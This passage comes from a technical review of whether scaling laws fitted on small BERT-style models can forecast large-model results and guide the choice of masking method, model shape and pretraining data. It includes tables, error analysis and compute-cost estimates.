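where Q is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tasks, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. When Q is close to 1, −ln Q is nearly equal to 1 − Q, so the formula then behaves like a power law for the error, as in the 2022 study. At low accuracy it flattens out towards the guessing level, which a straight line on logarithmic axes cannot do. They also left out runs less than five points above chance, much as one would leave out models below the critical size.

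They compared the direct formula with the common two-stage method, which predicts a loss from computing power and then accuracy from the loss. On runs with up to 6.7 times more computing power than those used for fitting, the direct formula missed by 2.0% on average and the two-stage methods by 6% to 7%. Another table in the paper gives the direct formula an average error of 4.7% over all twelve benchmarks, so the 2.0% may understate its error. Goodness-of-fit was again a poor guide to prediction accuracy. One of the two-stage methods had an average R² of 0.974 and still missed by 6.4%, and a more flexible direct formula fitted the data better than the simple one but predicted slightly worse.

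Whether encoders keep improving well beyond the size of BERT-Base may depend on how they are used. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) trained BERT-style models of 77 million to 1.2 billion parameters. When they finetuned the whole model for a collection of text-embedding tasks, larger models did better. When they left the pretrained model unchanged and trained only a small component on top, the two largest models did worse than the smallest. A scaling law measured after full finetuning may therefore not hold when the same models are used in another way.

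Park and colleagues finetuned the whole model and also found that larger models did better. With 15% of tokens masked, the average GLUE score was 88.9 at 150 million parameters, 90.2 at 380 million and 91.8 at 1.3 billion. The log-log slope of error against model size is about −0.13 for the first step and −0.14 for the second, with no sign yet of a floor, though three averages are limited evidence. More pretraining text, by contrast, stopped improving scores on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 after one to two trillion tokens, even though the pretraining loss kept falling. The BERT-Base of the 2022 study saw far less text, at most about 33 billion tokens.

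## Choosing between training methods, and the compute saved

Ivgi and colleagues used the two masking methods to test whether results from small models can predict which pretraining method will do better at full size. For each task, they fitted one power law to the eight small models pretrained with MLM and another to the eight pretrained with PMI masking. They extrapolated both power laws to the size of BERT-Base and picked the method with the higher predicted score. Then they trained a BERT-Base with each method to check the choice.

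The choice between random masking and PMI masking must be based on scores after finetuning, even though pretraining losses follow power laws much more closely. The two methods hide different tokens, so their losses are not comparable. Scoring both models on the same hidden tokens does not reliably show which is better after finetuning. Levine and colleagues hid one token at a time and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the missing token better. The model trained with random masking scored 2.96 and the one trained with PMI masking scored 21.85, yet the PMI model did better on SQuAD 2.0, RACE and GLUE.

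The table gives the gap between the two BERT-Base models in points (hundredths of the task's metric). A positive number means PMI masking did better.

| Task | Predicted gap | Actual gap | Right choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | +1.3 | +1.1 | Yes |
| MNLI | +0.2 | +0.2 | Yes |
| QNLI | +0.3 | +0.2 (−2.1 in the first version) | Yes (no in the first version) |
| SST-2 | −0.9 | −0.1 | Yes |
| RACE | +0.7 | +4.3 | Yes |
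| CoLA | +2.1 | −4.3 | No |
| SQuAD 2.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | Yes |
| MRPC | +0.3 | +1.2 | Yes |
| BoolQ | −1.7 | +2.2 | No |

The forecasts picked the better method on all four tasks where the fit had an R² of at least 0.95, and on three of the other five. Ivgi and colleagues conclude that scaling laws may be useful for choosing between methods when the fit is good enough.

Two inaccurate forecasts can still rank the methods correctly if they are wrong by about the same amount. On MNLI, both forecasts were 2.1 points too low, so the predicted gap was right. On SQuAD 1.1, they were too high by 1.3 and 1.5 points. The two ladders share their model shapes, training text and settings, so some of their errors cancel. On CoLA, the PMI forecast was almost exact but the MLM forecast was 6.4 points too low, so comparing them led to the wrong choice.

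### How strong the evidence is

Coin tosses would get all four choices right one time in 16, and at least seven of nine right about 9% of the time. The real chances are higher, because the nine tasks are not independent. They all use the same two pretrained BERT-Base models, and if one of those turned out badly by chance, it could do worse on several tasks at once.

On three of the four tasks with good fits, the actual gap is also too small to show which method is better. When two models answer the same n questions, the sampling error of the gap between them is roughly

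√(d / n)

where d is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. If d is 5%, the sampling error is about 0.2 points on MNLI, 0.3 on QNLI and 0.8 on SST-2. None of the three gaps is larger than that. On SST-2, the gap amounts to about one of the 872 evaluation examples. SQuAD 1.1 is the only one of the four with a gap of a full point, and there the forecast was very good.

The simpler rule of always choosing PMI masking did equally well, as it is also right on seven of the nine tasks. The original PMI paper already gave reason to follow it. Levine and colleagues trained BERT-Base-sized models for a million steps, and PMI masking beat random masking by 1.8 points on SQuAD 2.0, 2.3 on RACE and 1.0 on the GLUE average. The forecasts favored the other method on only two tasks, correctly on SST-2, where this gained 0.1 points, and wrongly on BoolQ, where it lost 2.2.

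SST-2 also passes the R² threshold only with MLM, and a comparison presumably needs both lines to fit well. Without SST-2, always choosing PMI masking is right on all three remaining tasks.

The forecasts were least informative on the tasks where the choice of method made the most difference. PMI masking produced its largest gain on RACE, 4.3 points, but the forecast was only 0.7. A researcher who saw that forecast might well have decided that the new method was not worth the trouble. On CoLA, the gap was just as large in the other direction, and the forecast favoured the wrong method.

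Some of the wrong choices may be due to chance variation in the large models, since Ivgi and colleagues pretrained only one BERT-Base per method. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) warn that a result from one pretrained model may not hold for the procedure that produced it. They pretrained BERT-Base 25 times, changing only the random starting parameters and the order of the training text, so that researchers could measure this variation. They recommend comparing two procedures by pretraining several models with each and resampling both the models and the test examples. One model per method is not enough to tell how much of the 4.3-point gap on CoLA comes from the masking and how much from chance.

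The gap may also depend on how long the models train. Levine and colleagues found that PMI masking beat a method that hides spans of random length by 1.5 points on RACE when models trained for a million steps, but by only 0.4 points when they trained for 2.4 million steps on the same text. Ivgi and colleagues trained their BERT-Base models for about 250,000 steps, which may favour the method that learns faster. A ladder that varies only model size cannot show whether the gap depends on training length.

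### The change to the QNLI result

In the February 2022 version, PMI masking scored 2.1 points lower than MLM on QNLI, although the forecast had put it slightly ahead. That version therefore counted the choice for QNLI as wrong and described the forecasts as right in "almost all" cases with a high R². In the October version, the choice counts as correct because PMI masking is 0.2 points better. Its score rose from 0.88 to 0.91, while the MLM score stayed the same. The appendix that lists the new score does not explain the change.

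The same revision changed the PMI results on SQuAD 2.0. R² rose from 0.70 to 0.86 and the forecast from 0.70 to 0.71, which implies a predicted gap of 2 to 3 points, not the 1.1 in the table. Ivgi and colleagues may have repeated some runs or corrected some entries.

The difference on QNLI is 2.3 points, or about 126 of the 5,463 evaluation examples, which is larger than any of the gaps on the four tasks with good fits. With the earlier figure, the forecasts were right on three of those four tasks. Coin tosses would get at least three right 31% of the time. With that same figure, always choosing PMI masking would have been right on six of the nine tasks, again the same number as the forecasts.

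### Choosing a model shape

Ivgi and colleagues discuss a second choice, between width-to-depth ratios of 32 and 64. Here they could compare pretraining losses directly, because both shapes train on the same problem. The lines for the two ratios cross, so a researcher who compared only small models would choose 32, but at the size of BERT-Base a ratio of 64 seems to do about as well and perhaps better.

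This is the main argument for fitting a line instead of comparing models at one size. Unfortunately, when two slopes are nearly equal, it is very hard to determine where their lines cross. If the losses are c₁ · N^α₁ and c₂ · N^α₂, they are equal at

N* = (c₁ / c₂)^(1 / (α₂ − α₁))

With MLM, the slopes are about −0.16 and −0.18, so the exponent is −50. A 1% error in the height of either line changes the model size at which they cross by a factor of about 1.6, and a 5% error changes it by a factor of more than 11. Even at ten times that size, the better shape's loss would be only about 4.5% lower than the other's.

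The confidence bands of the two lines overlap at large sizes, so Ivgi and colleagues say they cannot confidently predict a difference. They did not apply the same standard to the masking methods, where they took the higher forecast even though the 95% intervals for the MLM and PMI slopes overlap on all nine tasks. They also trained no large model with a ratio of 32, so the shape comparison remains unchecked.

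### Comparing candidates at one size

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested on a much larger scale whether extrapolation beats a plain comparison of small models, in this case for choosing the best pretraining text. They trained decoders on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which collection gave the better billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tasks.

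Ranking the collections by the scores of models with 150 million parameters gave the right answer for about 80% of pairs. By the usual estimate, each of these models takes about 2% of the computing power of a billion-parameter model. The main extrapolation method is again a two-stage one, from computing power C to loss L to accuracy:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The second equation is an S-shaped curve, and the other letters are constants to fit. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight variants, and none led to better choices than the single-size ranking for the same computing power. Training a ladder of every size up to 150 million parameters takes about 1.6 times as much computing power as training the 150-million model alone, and a researcher could use the difference to train a somewhat larger model instead.

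A ranking at one small size will be wrong at the target size if two trends cross in between. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the method's high success rate that such crossings are fairly rare among their collections. They add that the measured trends cross often, but real crossings are hard to tell from noise. For some collections, the standard deviation between seeds at a billion parameters was up to 2 points on most tasks. Success also depends heavily on the task. Small models could rank the collections on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with very little compute. On BoolQ, where the 2022 study's forecast also led to the wrong choice, the only models that did better than chance were billion-parameter models partway through training.

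These results may not carry over to masking methods. The models are decoders that answer without finetuning, and the candidates differ in their training text. The target is also only about 8 times larger than the 150-million model, while BERT-Base is 13.5 times larger than the largest small encoder. Still, DataDecide includes a comparison that the 2022 study lacks. Ivgi and colleagues had already trained the eight-layer models but do not report how often those models alone would have picked the better masking method, so it is unclear whether fitting the lines helped.

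Later work has reduced the compute needed for single-size comparisons. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave small models written solutions to the tasks, which such models can follow long before they can produce their own. They checked how often the next token was among a model's five most likely guesses, giving more weight to common tokens. This measure correctly ranked more than 85% of pairs of DataDecide collections, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. But it was the best of 80 measures on a test where the right ranking was already known, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new collections.

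Training settings can also change such rankings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that, at standard learning rates, the correlation between small and large models' rankings of text collections was below 0.75. With learning rates under 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model tested. Ivgi and colleagues used one peak learning rate, 10⁻⁴, for both masking methods. If the methods respond differently to that rate at small sizes, part of the predicted gap may come from the learning rate.

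### The compute saved

To estimate the cost of training, Ivgi and colleagues use the formula

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters without embeddings and D the number of tokens the model processes. If every model processes the same number of tokens, D cancels out and only the parameter counts matter. The eight models in the ladder have 15.9 million parameters in total and BERT-Base has 84.9 million, so pretraining the ladder takes about one-fifth of the computing power. The eight-layer model alone accounts for 40% of the ladder's cost.

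Finetuning reduces the saving, partly because small models need more epochs. When Ivgi and colleagues included all the tuning and finetuning runs for the nine tasks, the ladder still took 2.5 times less compute than training the large model. If the large model's figure covers only pretraining, tuning and finetuning the small models took slightly more compute than pretraining them.

The fivefold figure depends on two assumptions:

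- **Equal numbers of tokens.** Early stopping means that the models did not in fact all train for the same time. Many developers now also give larger models more text. If tokens grew in proportion to parameters, as in DataDecide, pretraining the same ladder would cost about 107 times less than pretraining BERT-Base.
- **No cost for the output layer.** The formula ignores the layer that scores every word in the vocabulary, which is large compared with the rest of a tiny model. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, counting this layer would reduce the saving to about 4 times if the model scores only the hidden tokens, and to about 2 times if it scores every token.

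The estimate also leaves out the compute needed to search for pretraining settings. Trying six settings at every size would make the ladder of smaller models use more compute than one BERT-Base run, and Lourie and colleagues needed far more than six to forecast accurately.

A researcher who uses small models to choose a training method usually still has to train the winner at full size. Suppose there are m candidates, and each one's ladder of small models takes 1/r of the compute of a large run. Choosing with ladders and then training the winner takes the compute of m/r + 1 large runs, compared with m for training every candidate at full size. For two masking methods, that is about 1.4 runs instead of 2 if r is 5, and 1.8 instead of 2 if r is 2.5. In the second case, the researcher saves 10% of the compute but can't compare the two large models directly. With ten candidates, the compute falls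 from 10 runs to about 3 if r is 5, or 5 if r is 2.5.

The savings would also grow with the size of the target model, as Ivgi and colleagues expect, because training the ladder of small models takes the same amount of compute whatever the target. But they trained nothing larger than BERT-Base, and a larger target would require extrapolating further. They did not compare running times because they trained the models on different machines. They expect to save more time than compute, since the small models can all train at once.
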